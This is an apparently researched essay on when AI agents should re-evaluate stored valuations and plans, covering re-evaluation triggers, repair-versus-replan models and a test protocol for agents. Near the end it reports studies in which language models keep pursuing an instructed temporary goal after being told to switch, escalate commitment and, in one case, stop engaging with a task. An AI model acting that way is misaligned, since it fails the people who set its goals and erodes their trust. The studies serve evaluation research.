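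Price data give much less support for a sharp edge at small gaps. Firms often correct errors of 1 or 2 per cent and leave much larger ones alone, so an evaluator should treat the calculated edge as a typical size for corrections, not as a maximum error. The weather feed had a stored value of $1,000, and its strict band ended at 45 log points. If the chance of re-evaluation instead rises in proportion to the gap, and the agent re-evaluates just as often on average, the gap will exceed 84 log points about 1 per cent of the time. At those times, the feed would be worth less than about $430 or more than about $2,300.

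How far this applies depends on how the agent decides to re-evaluate. A programmer can write code that compares an error tally with a fixed number, which gives the agent a strict threshold that an evaluator can read from the code. An agent that judges afresh in each session whether replanning is worth the effort is more like a shop or manufacturer, because its decision may depend on how busy it is and what else it is already reviewing.

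## Choosing a re-evaluation trigger for an AI agent

The designer of an AI agent can choose what makes it re-evaluate, whereas economists have to infer firms' pricing habits from data. The trigger can be a measured loss, a date, a change in something the valuation depends on, a surprising outcome, or a request from someone else. Each trigger misses some errors, so the choice depends on how the valuation is likely to go wrong and what the agent can easily observe.

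| Trigger | What the agent must observe | What it misses | When it suits the weather feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss passes a threshold | Forecast errors with and without the feed | A better alternative the agent has never tried | The feed's worth changes gradually |
| Timetable | The date | Everything that happens between dates | The agent has no cheap sign of the gap |
| Changed dependency | The facts behind the stored $1,000 | Facts the agent never recorded | Rival sources or the utility's orders change in visible steps |
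| Surprise | Outcomes, and what the valuation implies they should be | Errors that lead to the expected outcomes | The feed sometimes fails, which shows what happens without it |
| Outside request | Messages from people entitled to ask | Whatever those people don't know or won't mention | The utility changes what it wants |

### Measured losses and dates

If the agent can easily compare its errors with and without the feed, a threshold on the measured loss is the best trigger for gradual changes. If the fresh value follows a random walk, a timetable causes three times as much loss from errors as the threshold does for the same number of re-evaluations.

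Control engineers face the same choice. A digital controller normally measures a system at fixed intervals, whereas an event-triggered one responds only when a measurement passes a limit. *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) shows that the event-triggered method performs better for some simple systems.

A loss threshold fails when the agent compares the paid feed with the wrong alternative. If a free service launches and the agent hasn't tried it, the agent's forecasts without the paid feed are as poor as before, so the feed still appears to be worth $1,000.

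A timetable needs only a clock, so it suits an agent with no indicator that is easy to check, and it can back up any other trigger. Too short an interval can do harm even when planning causes no delay. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a language model play a survival game and explore a partly hidden network. They told it to write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. It did best at intermediate intervals in both tasks, and in the network it backtracked most when it planned at every step. The tasks paused while the model planned, so delay cannot explain the result. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent switching between imperfect plans makes behaviour unstable.

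### Changed dependencies

The stored $1,000 is based on facts the agent used in January, such as the utility's order for daily forecasts, the cost of a forecasting error and the available rival sources. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes that the software coordinating a group of agents should record everything each task reads. A stored result stays valid as long as nothing in its record has changed. In one of the paper's coding examples, an agent deletes an attribute that another agent's code still reads, and the error appears only in the final tests. The plan had not listed that dependency, which is why the record should come from what the agents actually read.

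Mraz and colleagues suggest treating an agent's searches as part of what it read. If the agent looked for free weather data in January and found none, the absence of a free service is one of the facts behind the $1,000. The January record can't include a rival launched in June, but repeating the search every month would catch the launch, which the error comparison misses.

This trigger can also fire too often. If the agent's forecasting model receives a small update every week, a strict rule would have the agent re-evaluate the feed every week. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) avoids this problem for agents in changing physical environments by scoring how much the situation has changed since the last plan. The score covers elapsed time, the agent's movement, and changes in objects and hazards. The agent replans when the score reaches a threshold.

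Prioritized sweeping, a reinforcement learning method that Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson published in 1993, applies a threshold to each stored value separately. Each value is the program's learned estimate of how good a situation is. When one value changes, the program estimates how much each value that depends on it would change. It queues those that would change by more than a small threshold, recomputes the one with the largest estimated change first, and repeats the check for the values that depend on that one.

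Suppose the utility lowers the price it puts on forecasting errors by 20 per cent. The feed's value falls by about $200 a month, and the value of a minor source, stored at $50, falls by $10. With a threshold of $30, the agent updates its valuation of the feed but not of the minor source. If its notes record the reduction in errors separately from the price of an error, the agent can make the update with a single multiplication and no new test.

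### Surprise and outside requests

A surprising outcome can show that a valuation is outdated even when the agent has lost nothing. If the feed goes offline for two days and the forecasts stay as accurate as before, a loss threshold would not trigger a re-evaluation, because there was no loss. But if the feed were worth $1,000 a month, the forecasts should have become less accurate without it.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tests a surprise trigger in a two-player cooking game. The agent estimates its partner's current task from the partner's moves. It interrupts its own task when a move is very unlikely under that estimate, as long as the estimate is confident and stable and the agent has not just replanned. The table gives the average score in three settings, with replans per game in brackets.

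| Kitchen and partner's speciality | Surprise | Every ten steps | Partner finishes a task or holds a relevant item | A language model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 (2) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Ring-shaped, fetching ingredients | 506 (9) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

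Scores varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 410 in the first setting, so most of these score differences mean little. The difference in the number of replans is much clearer. An agent can afford a hundred needless replans at a few cents each, but not at $300 each, the price of the forecasting agent's 50-day test.

Noticing a change was not enough to make an agent act on it. In the open kitchen, the agent without the trigger identified its partner's task about as accurately as the agent with it (78 per cent of the time, compared with 79). But even when its estimate was correct, it chose or continued an unsuitable task at 41 per cent of decision points, compared with 20 per cent for the agent with the trigger. A forecasting agent could also read about a free rival to its feed and keep renewing the feed on the basis of its stored value, so the trigger has to interrupt the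 renewal.

A trigger based on surprise cannot detect an error that produces exactly the outcomes the agent expects, as with the agent that bought 100 weather stations when 50 would have been better.

An outside request is the most direct way to catch a change in what the utility wants. If the utility stops needing daily forecasts, the forecasts stay just as accurate, and only the utility knows that they matter less. The agent must be able to tell who is asking, because a rival supplier might request a re-evaluation every week, while the feed's own supplier has no reason to request one. The agent can treat suppliers' messages as news to check and let only the utility order a full comparison.

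The designer should also test whether the agent acts on such requests. In Paglieri and colleagues' survival game, a model trained to plan followed human-written plans more reliably than less trained versions. With those plans it collected diamonds, which no agent did without human help.

An agent can combine several triggers. The controller in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* receives timed, failure and hazard signals, and can skip a replan, limit its budget, or relax the limits after repeated failures. It also prevents replans in rapid succession.

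### Deciding whether to think

These triggers are substitutes for a calculation the agent could in principle make directly, of whether more thought is worth the time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a method for this in 1991, as part of a field called metareasoning. Their agent always has a default action, and it treats each computation as another possible action. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the loss from the time it takes. The agent keeps performing the most valuable computation until none has a positive value, then carries out the default action.

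Suppose the default is to renew the feed at $750 a month. The agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the feed is worth $500 a month, in which case dropping it would save $3,000 over the next year. The expected benefit of finding out is $600, so a $300 test is worthwhile. If the chance were 5 per cent, the expected benefit would be $150 and the agent should renew without testing. If the feed cost $100 a month, the agent would renew whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

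Working out the value of every possible line of thought would take too long, so Russell and Wefald value each step as if the agent would act immediately after it. This shortcut can undervalue a series of steps. One day of testing is very unlikely to overturn the January comparison, but 50 days might, so an agent that values each day separately may never start testing.

Researchers have also studied how firmly an agent should hold to its intentions. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast. The designer fixed each agent's policy in advance.

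Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, used Russell and Wefald's method to let the agent decide when to reconsider its plan. Before each step, the agent compared the value of the next planned action with the estimated value of deliberating again. It outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld, a simple simulation in which agents push tiles into holes that appear and disappear. But it had to know how its environment changed, and that pattern had to stay the same.

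The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani objects that existing rules for reconsidering intentions, when detailed enough to use, are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. Simple triggers avoid heavy computation, but someone has to fit them to each task.

### Repairing, replanning or abandoning a damaged plan

A re-evaluation may force changes to a whole plan. If the feed loses most of its value, the agent may have to revise its budget, its contracts and the maintenance planner's arrangements. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) analyses how much of such a plan an agent should keep.

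In Tewari's model, a plan is a set of actions, some of which depend on others. An event such as a withdrawn tool breaks one or more of them. The depth of damage, d, is the share of the remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. The agent can repair the affected part, make a fresh plan, or abandon the goal, for instance by handing it to a person. The three choices are worth:

Repair: V − Q(d) − R(d) − λm(d)

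Replan: V − C − λM

Abandon: W

V is the value of the best plan now available, and Q(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is. Repair has a computing cost of R(d) and changes m(d) actions, while replanning has a computing cost of C and changes M actions. The stability price, λ, is the loss each changed action causes for the people and systems that relied on the old plan.

Repair gets harder and less satisfactory as the damage deepens, while the value of a fresh plan stays the same. The agent should therefore repair the plan up to a threshold depth of damage and replan beyond it. In Tewari's illustration, the plan has 30 remaining actions, V is 40, C is 3 and a fresh plan changes 24 actions. If nobody relies on the plan (λ = 0), the threshold is 0.32, so the agent should replan once the damage reaches about ten actions. If each change imposes a loss of 0.25 on others, the threshold is 0.65,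 or about 20 actions.

When the stability price is 0.67 or more, repairing the plan is better than replanning, however deep the damage. Abandoning the goal by handing it over may be better still. If handing it over is worth 30, that is better than replanning once the stability price exceeds 0.29, and the agent should then repair shallow damage and hand over the goal when the damage is deeper.

The structure of a plan determines how far damage spreads. When one action breaks at random, the average number affected is 1 + R/n, where n is the number of actions and R is the number of pairs in which one depends on the other, directly or indirectly. In a 12-step plan where each step depends on the one before, a break affects 6.5 steps on average. If the plan consists of three separate four-step chains, a break affects only 2.5. This measure overstates the damage when a substitute exists. For example,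 if a free service supplies the same readings as the cancelled feed, the later steps can continue.

Measuring the depth also costs money, so it is worth doing only if the answer could change the choice. Suppose a repair would save $400 over a fresh plan if the damage is shallow, but cost $300 more if it is deep. If both are equally likely, the agent should pay up to $150 to find out. If the damage is 95 per cent likely to be deep, the information is worth only $20, and the agent should usually replan without checking.

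### Patches and rebuilds

Tewari also considers a plan that suffers repeated disruptions. Here the agent can keep a worsening plan, and if every revision has a fixed cost, it should do so within an inaction band. In a simple two-period version, the agent should keep the plan while the loss per period is below the revision cost divided by 2 − p, where p is the chance of a new disruption. If a revision costs $500 and p is 20 per cent, the limit is $278 a month. If p is 80 per cent, the limit rises to $417 because a corrected plan would probably not stay correct for long.

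Repairs can leave problems behind, which Tewari calls patch debt. Each patch makes the next one less attractive, and rebuilding the plan eventually becomes better if the burden of old patches grows enough to outweigh the extra effort of rebuilding. Otherwise, it can be best to keep patching forever. The result assumes that every patch adds to this burden, which is untrue of a repair that also tidies up the plan.

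The feed's stored value can accumulate patches in the same way. Suppose the agent revises it once a quarter. A patch, which rescales the old number using the error tally, costs $50, and a full comparison costs $800. Each patch since the last full comparison adds $20 a month to the loss, because patching leaves other January assumptions unchanged. The best policy is four patches followed by a full comparison, which costs an average of $320 a quarter, compared with $800 for a full comparison every time. If a full comparison cost only $100, the agent should never patch.

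All of this is theory. Tewari proves the main results and checks them numerically. The checks included about 1.6 million evaluations of the one-disruption model, which produced no violations. In all 59 random versions of the repeated model, the best policy was a threshold rule. These checks make a mathematical mistake less likely, but Tewari ran no experiment on a deployed agent and did not estimate any of the costs from data.

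### A benchmark with no overall winner

The best evidence on these strategies comes from a travel-planning benchmark that Tewari cites. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three systems itineraries that had become impossible because a flight, hotel or attraction was no longer available. In 500 cases one thing went wrong, and 125 of these had no valid solution, so the correct response was to report that. In another 200, two or three things went wrong at once.

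The replanning system used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a logic solver to build a new itinerary. The repair system used no language model and replaced the broken part of the plan, widening the repair if that failed. The editing system had a language model add, replace or delete individual items. These are the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model.

| | Full replanning | Step-by-step repair | Local editing |
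|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Success, several disruptions | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Original plan kept, one disruption | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Original plan kept, several disruptions | 57% | 87% | 86% |
| Tokens per case, one disruption | 1,369 | 0 | 23,469 |
| Tokens per case, several disruptions | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |

The figures for how much of the plan survived cover only successful repairs. No strategy was best on every measure. Replanning had the highest success rate after several disruptions, but with two other language models its success rate fell to 84–86 per cent, below the repair system's. Repair usually took about two seconds, but it reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 harder cases.

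Local editing used 17 times as many tokens as full replanning after one disruption and 42 times as many after several, and it succeeded less often. Its only advantage in this comparison was that it kept more of the original plan. The two systems also differed in feedback, budgets and permitted options, so Yuan and colleagues caution against attributing the results to the strategies alone.

### If planning becomes free

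Tewari claims that once planning is free, only other people's reliance on a plan justifies keeping it. If nobody relies on the plan and a new one is better than giving up, the agent should replan after every disturbance. The fourth-root rule seems to conflict with this because it implies that the inaction band narrows only slowly as computation gets cheaper. The table compares the two using Tewari's illustrative figures.

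| Cost of a fresh plan | Replan above this depth if nobody relies on the plan | Replan above this depth if each change costs others 0.25 | Width of band under the fourth-root rule (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

Tewari's threshold and the fourth-root band agree when the cost is exactly zero and nobody relies on the plan, but Tewari's threshold shrinks much faster as the cost falls. A hundredfold fall in cost makes it 34 times smaller and the band only about three times narrower.

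One reason is that when damage is shallow in Tewari's illustration, the repair cost and the loss of quality rise almost in proportion to it. The fourth-root rule assumes a quadratic loss, which is much smaller than a proportional one for small gaps.

The other reason is that the models differ in what happens afterwards. The table's depth thresholds come from Tewari's one-disruption model, in which the chosen plan runs to completion. In the fourth-root model, the fresh value keeps moving, which turns a square-root rule into a fourth-root one. Tewari's model of repeated disruptions is closer to the band model, though its damage accumulates and never reverses by itself.

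The two approaches also define the cost differently. Tewari separates the cost of computing from the cost of disrupting others, whereas ψ in the fourth-root formula can include both. In the weather-feed example, ψ was $800, with $300 for the test and $500 for staff time. If the test became free, the band would narrow only from 45 to 40 log points. The remaining band would come entirely from other people's reliance on the old value, which fits Tewari's claim.

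If the agent could previously see the gap only by running the test, making the test free would let it watch the gap continuously. It would then wait for a larger error before acting, 40 log points instead of 21, but its average error would still fall.

In practice, Tewari's claim depends most on the assumption that a fresh plan is the best one available. In an extension of the model, replanning can fail. If it fails 10 per cent of the time, success is worth 40 and giving up is worth 20, replanning has an expected loss of 2 even when it is free, which is two thirds of the original computing cost. Paglieri and colleagues' results also suggest that replanning can do harm, since planning at every step made performance worse even before they counted its cost.

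Stored valuations have the same problem because a test gives only an estimate. Suppose the stored value has a typical error of 10 log points and a free test has an independent typical error of 15. Replacing the stored value with the test result would make the valuation less accurate. The agent should average the two, with a weight of about 31 per cent on the test. Free planning therefore removes the reason to ignore new evidence, but an agent with an imperfect planner may still be right to give its old valuation most of the weight.

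### Setting a trigger

A designer can set a trigger for the weather feed, or any similar valuation, in this order:

1. **Record the basis of the valuation.** Store the date, the calculation, the facts the agent read and the searches it made alongside the $1,000.
2. **Match triggers to likely errors.** For the feed, use the error comparison for gradual decline, a monthly search for new rivals, surprise for outages, and a request from the utility for a change in its needs.
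3. **Estimate the costs.** Separate the cost of checking from the cost of changing, and include the time of everyone who relies on the valuation.
4. **Calculate a starting threshold.** Use the band formula if the agent can see the gap cheaply, and the two-cost review rule if it cannot. For the feed, the review rule gives a threshold of 21 log points.
5. **Check cheaply before paying for a full comparison.** Skip the cheap check if its result could not change what the agent does next.
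6. **Set a minimum and a maximum interval.** The feed's value typically moves by about 11 log points in three months, so a second test within that time would have only about a 6 per cent chance of finding a change worth making. The review rule gives a maximum of 23 months. A request from the utility, or a large visible change, should override the minimum.
7. **Put the trigger in code or train the agent to use it.** Paglieri and colleagues found that models told to plan "only when necessary" often planned either always or never.
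8. **Log every re-evaluation.** Record what triggered it, what it cost and how much the valuation changed, then adjust the threshold.

The log also shows whether the trigger is well set. Under both the simple threshold rule and the simple timetable, an agent with the best setting spends as much on re-evaluation as it loses through errors. If the agent spends ten times as much as it loses, the trigger is too tight, and the agent should widen the threshold by a factor of about 1.8 or lengthen the interval by a factor of about 3.2. If it loses ten times as much as it spends, it should narrow the threshold or shorten the interval by the same factors. When the value has a steady trend and little random movement, spending at the best setting is twice the loss.

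Constant plan changes are the most visible sign of a trigger that is too tight. The agent may cancel the feed, reconnect it and cancel it again, or run test after test that confirms the stored number. People may stop relying on its plans. But frequent changes don't prove that the trigger is too tight, because some of them are improvements. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), replanning reduced the share of ordinary-language plan steps that perfectly matched a human's from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent, but the agents completed more of their subgoals. A designer should therefore compare results before and after the changes.

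When the trigger is too loose, most re-evaluations happen only because the maximum interval has run out, and they usually find errors far beyond the threshold. The utility's staff may learn of a free rival to the feed months before the agent responds to it, or patches may pile up without a full comparison. If the agent keeps renewing the feed after its own notes record that a free service has replaced it, narrowing the threshold will not help. The designer needs to connect the trigger to the renewal decision.

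## Testing an agent for an inaction band

When a language model decides whether to replan, its code contains no explicit threshold, so an evaluator has to change how useful a means is for the agent's goal and observe what the agent does. Psychologists have run similar tests on animals since the 1980s.

### Outcome devaluation

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or out of habit. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson were among the first to separate the two by making the food less attractive. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the usual method. Experimenters pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, and then return the rat to the lever. They call the behaviour goal-directed if the rat stops pressing and habitual if it carries on.

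During the test, the lever delivers no food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that this prevents new learning. If the rat tasted the spoiled food after each press, it could learn to stop pressing without using what it already knew about the lever.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a gentler version. Mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before one test they fed on that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another they fed on a different flavour. Each mouse took both tests, in varying order, and the researchers checked that it had not eaten more before one test than the other. Mice with limited training pressed less after feeding on the flavour they had worked for.

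Renewing the weather feed is the forecasting agent's equivalent of pressing the lever. The evaluator can lower the worth of forecasts, as in the animal test, or make the feed contribute less to them. Under a threshold rule, small changes should have no effect, so the test needs changes of several sizes. The evaluator can try each change on a separate, identical copy of the agent, which is an advantage over testing animals.

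### The protocol

A simulated utility is the easiest setting, since years of decisions can pass quickly and the evaluator controls what the feed contributes.

1. Let the agent value the feed and come to rely on it. Some copies should renew it for three simulated months and others for 24. With costs and volatility held constant, a threshold rule predicts no difference between them, whereas a habit might strengthen with use.
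2. Lower the feed's fresh value by a set amount in each group. For example, a free source could supply the same readings on some days. If every day matters equally, covering 18 per cent of days cuts the feed's worth from $1,000 to about $820, a gap of 20 log points. Covering 10, 33 or 55 per cent produces gaps of about 10, 40 or 80.
3. Order one spare copy in each group to re-evaluate. Its answer is the fresh value as this agent would work it out, which may differ from what the evaluator intended.
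4. Leave one group's feed unchanged, to find out how often the agent re-evaluates anyway.
5. Deliver the same total change as a single jump in some groups and as many small steps in others.
6. Repeat the test with a different cost of replanning, then with a different volatility. The agent needs some experience of the new conditions before measurement starts.
7. Record every comparison the agent runs, every number it stores and the highest price it will pay. An agent can re-evaluate the feed and rightly keep it, so renewal alone doesn't prove that it did nothing.

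Twenty copies in each group would be a reasonable start. If none of the twenty re-evaluates at a gap of 10 log points, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true chance of re-evaluation at that gap is below 14 per cent.

Magnani, Gorry and Oprea (2016), in *Time and State Dependence in an Ss Decision Experiment*, ran a similar test on people. Participants watched an ideal price move up or down at random five times a second, and earned less the further their own price was from it. They could press the space bar to pay a fixed cost and close the gap. Each round ended at a random time, after 40 seconds on average in the example given to participants. An evaluator should also end the test at a random time, because an agent that knows the test ends next month has little reason to re-evaluate now.

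On average, participants adjusted very close to the best threshold, but they had no true inaction region. They sometimes acted on small gaps and sometimes left large ones uncorrected, and their timing depended partly on elapsed time. An evaluator who reports only an agent's average correction could therefore mistake a loose tendency to ignore small gaps for a strict inaction band. Reporting the probability of re-evaluation at each gap size is more informative.

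### Changing the cost and the volatility

If re-evaluating the feed costs $32 and the agent can see the gap, the optimal band ends at a gap of 20 log points. Raising the cost sixteenfold, to $512, should double that limit to 40. Raising volatility fourfold, from 22.5 to 90 per cent a year, should also double the limit.

The rise in cost would lengthen the time between re-evaluations from about 9.5 months to 38, and the rise in volatility would shorten it from about 9.5 months to 2.4. An agent that weighs the cost only against the loss from its current gap, ignoring the value of waiting, would quadruple its band after the rise in cost and keep it the same after the rise in volatility.

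A well-chosen timetable also passes this test. Its interval quadruples with the rise in cost and falls to a quarter with the rise in volatility, and the typical gap at re-evaluation doubles in both cases. The evaluator can use these ratios to check whether the agent responds sensibly to its circumstances, but not to identify its rule. For that, the evaluator needs to measure how much the gaps and intervals vary, because a threshold fixes the gap and lets the interval vary, while a timetable fixes the interval and lets the gap vary.

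The measured ratios will probably be rough, because a slightly misplaced edge barely reduces the agent's payoff. A ratio of 1.7 or 2.3 would still fit the model, but a ratio of 1 or 4 would not.

The direction of the effects seems to hold beyond the quadratic model. In numerical solutions of 25 random versions of Tewari's model of repeated disruptions, higher revision costs never narrowed the band, and more frequent disruptions widened it in 22 versions.

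### Raising the value and lowering it again

A separate test shows whether the agent adopts a means at one value and abandons it at another. With the $750 fee and $3,600 connection cost used earlier, Dixit's triggers are $976 for connecting the feed and $594 for cancelling it. The evaluator starts with the feed disconnected and worth $500, raises its value until the agent connects it, then lowers the value until the agent cancels.

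The evaluator should tell the agent the current value every month, so that an outdated valuation cannot delay either decision. The rise and fall should also be part of a longer series that moves at random, because an agent that detects a steady trend has good reason to shift both triggers.

The control makes connecting and reconnecting free, which should move both triggers to $750. If the agent still keeps the feed at $650, the cost of reconnecting doesn't explain why.

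In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task close to this one. The player fills a net with crab, octopus or fish from offers that drift and sometimes jump. The net holds only one kind, so switching loses whatever is in it. At each choice, the researchers calculated the value of abandoning the current kind. They estimated the value at which each player was equally likely to stay or switch, which would be zero for a perfect player.

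| Player | Value at which staying and switching were equally likely | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | -1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no figure because it switched only once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. Most of the models, like people, held on too long, and the differences between models were large. But the offers were always in view, so no model had to give anything up to see them, and the researchers did not vary the switching cost by set amounts. The figures therefore measure persistence beyond what the lost contents justify, not the width of an inaction band.

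### Signatures of each rule

The table covers five explanations for an agent that keeps renewing the feed. The kurtosis figures again assume a random walk with no trend.

| Test | Threshold rule | Timetable | Random re-evaluation | Learning trap | Feed valued for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump inside the band | No re-evaluation | Waits for the date | Same chance as before | No re-evaluation | Keeps the feed |
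| One jump past the edge | Re-evaluates at once | Waits for the date | Same chance as before | No re-evaluation if the situation looks familiar | Keeps the feed |
| The same fall in small steps | Re-evaluates when the total reaches the edge | Waits for the date | Same chance as before | No re-evaluation | Keeps the feed |
| Gaps at re-evaluation | Nearly equal (kurtosis 1) | Varied (kurtosis 3) | Very varied (kurtosis 6) | None to measure | Irrelevant to keeping it |
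| Time between re-evaluations | Varies | Fixed | Varies, with no link to the gap | No end in sight | Irrelevant to keeping it |
| Replanning costs 16 times more | Band doubles | Interval quadruples, if the agent chose it well | No change | Still no re-evaluation | Keeps the feed |
| Free proof that the feed is permanently useless | Drops it | Drops it by the next date | Drops it at the next re-evaluation | Drops it | Accepts the proof and keeps the feed |

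The last row is the most useful for an agent that has never re-evaluated, because only an attachment to the feed itself should survive free and conclusive proof. An agent with that attachment may still re-evaluate the feed correctly as a means, because it keeps the feed for another reason.

Real agents may combine rules from several columns. For example, an agent might re-evaluate once a year and also whenever a visible loss passes a threshold. Small gaps would then last until the yearly review, but large ones would not.

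### Whether language models value means as means

An agent can have an inaction band around the value of a means only if it values the means for what it leads to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models value means this way. They repeatedly asked each model which of two situations it preferred, and worked out a utility for each situation from the answers.

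The researchers tested for instrumental value with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. One starting situation might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a model that values the starting situations purely as means should value them at 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers looked for the ending rewards that best explained the model's utilities for all four situations, and measured the remaining error.

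The error fell substantially as models became larger. It stayed high when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the good fit came from real links between the situations rather than from a method that could fit anything.

This is fairly good evidence that larger models' stated preferences have the structure the protocol needs. It is not evidence of whether they have an inaction band, because each scenario covered a single point in time, and no model had stored a valuation or faced a penalty for revising one. A follow-up could let a model record a value for the first situation, cut that situation's chance of success from 70 per cent to 60, 50 or 30, and see when the model changed the recorded value.

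### Returning from an instrumental goal

Experiments on goal drift come closer, because the agent pursues a means for a while and must then stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio with the lasting goal of minimising carbon emissions. The instructions told the agent to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. At that point, the agent had to sell its high-emission shares.

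The profit phase lasted up to 64 trading quarters, and the researchers scored the next ten. They measured drift through action, such as buying the wrong shares, separately from drift through inaction, or failing to sell the old ones. Each score ran from 0 to 1, relative to an agent that had pursued low emissions throughout.

Across models, drift was larger through inaction than through action, and it grew with the length of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 quarters.

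The effect of length is hard to explain with an inaction band. Profit lost its purpose just as completely after 16 quarters as after 64, so a threshold rule predicts the same response. A habit fits the effect better. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of equal length, most drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. Arike and colleagues suggest that models copy the pattern of earlier behaviour in their context, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

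Newer models do better, but some still fail to sell. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models a temporary goal of low emissions and a lasting goal of profit. Most of the newer models recognised when to switch goals and drifted little afterwards. The main exceptions were Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models then took over from GPT-4o mini, ten quarters after it should have switched. When the temporary phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten more quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and spent new money on profitable shares, but kept the old low-emission ones.

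That combination resembles hysteresis, since the agents stopped buying the old shares but didn't sell the ones they held. Neither study varied the cost of selling, though, so we can't tell whether a cost was responsible. The temporary goal also lost its whole purpose in one step, so the experiments tested only one very large gap. They can show that an agent fails to let go of a means, but not how large the gap must be before a better agent would let go.

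A case in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) looks more like an agent never revisiting its valuation. GPT-5.4, running a simulated company's finances, analysed the business in month 0 and never repeated the analysis. It reasoned from increasingly outdated figures until month 27, then stopped engaging and ran out of cash. A band wide enough to explain this would have been extremely costly, so a trap or a failure to keep working is more likely, though one case can't show which.

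### Sunk costs and escalation

An agent that responds to money already spent could appear to have a very wide band. The evidence on language models is mixed and depends heavily on the setting.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini, based on a classic experiment. The model invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how that division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two. It gave a failing division $4.65 million on average if it had chosen that division itself, and slightly more, $5.18 million, if a predecessor had. People in the original experiment, by contrast, invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

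The results changed when two models discussed the decision. They escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials when they were equal partners, and in 46.2 per cent when one only advised the other. In another study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, and it gave that division 69 per cent of the money on average. The executive also held stock options tied to the division and feared losing the job, so either present self-interest or past investment could explain the allocation.

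*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in the model gpt-oss-120B. The measured effect was exactly zero in nine of 12 conditions and within 2 percentage points of zero in the rest, with 160 responses per condition.

Agents with a record of earlier work behave differently. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked agents to answer questions by searching a small set of invented documents. Some agents started with a record of up to ten search steps that led nowhere. Others started with an equally long record of neutral searches, which separates the effect of failed work from the effect of a long context.

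Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after ten failed steps than after ten neutral ones. For seven of them, the switching rate was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points lower. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 per cent of trials after neutral steps and 23.5 per cent after failed ones.

It made no detectable difference whether the notes described the work as the agent's own or a previous assistant's. Together with Barkett and colleagues' first study, this suggests that feeling responsible for an investment isn't why models persist. It seems more likely that they are continuing a pattern in the context, as in the goal-drift experiments.

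These studies vary who made an investment or how much failed work came before, so none of them measures an inaction band. A band depends on how far the fresh value has moved from the stored one and how much effort it takes to find out. For the protocol, the studies are mainly useful as a reason to vary the agent's history separately from the gap between the two values.

### How the test can mislead

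The change may be weaker than the evaluator thinks. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that when an outcome is poorly devalued, goal-directed actions look like habits, because a person who still wants the outcome has good reason to keep acting. Likewise, an agent that distrusts the free weather source has good reason to keep the paid feed. The evaluator can detect this by forcing the spare copy to re-evaluate the feed, because the copy will still value it at close to $1,000.

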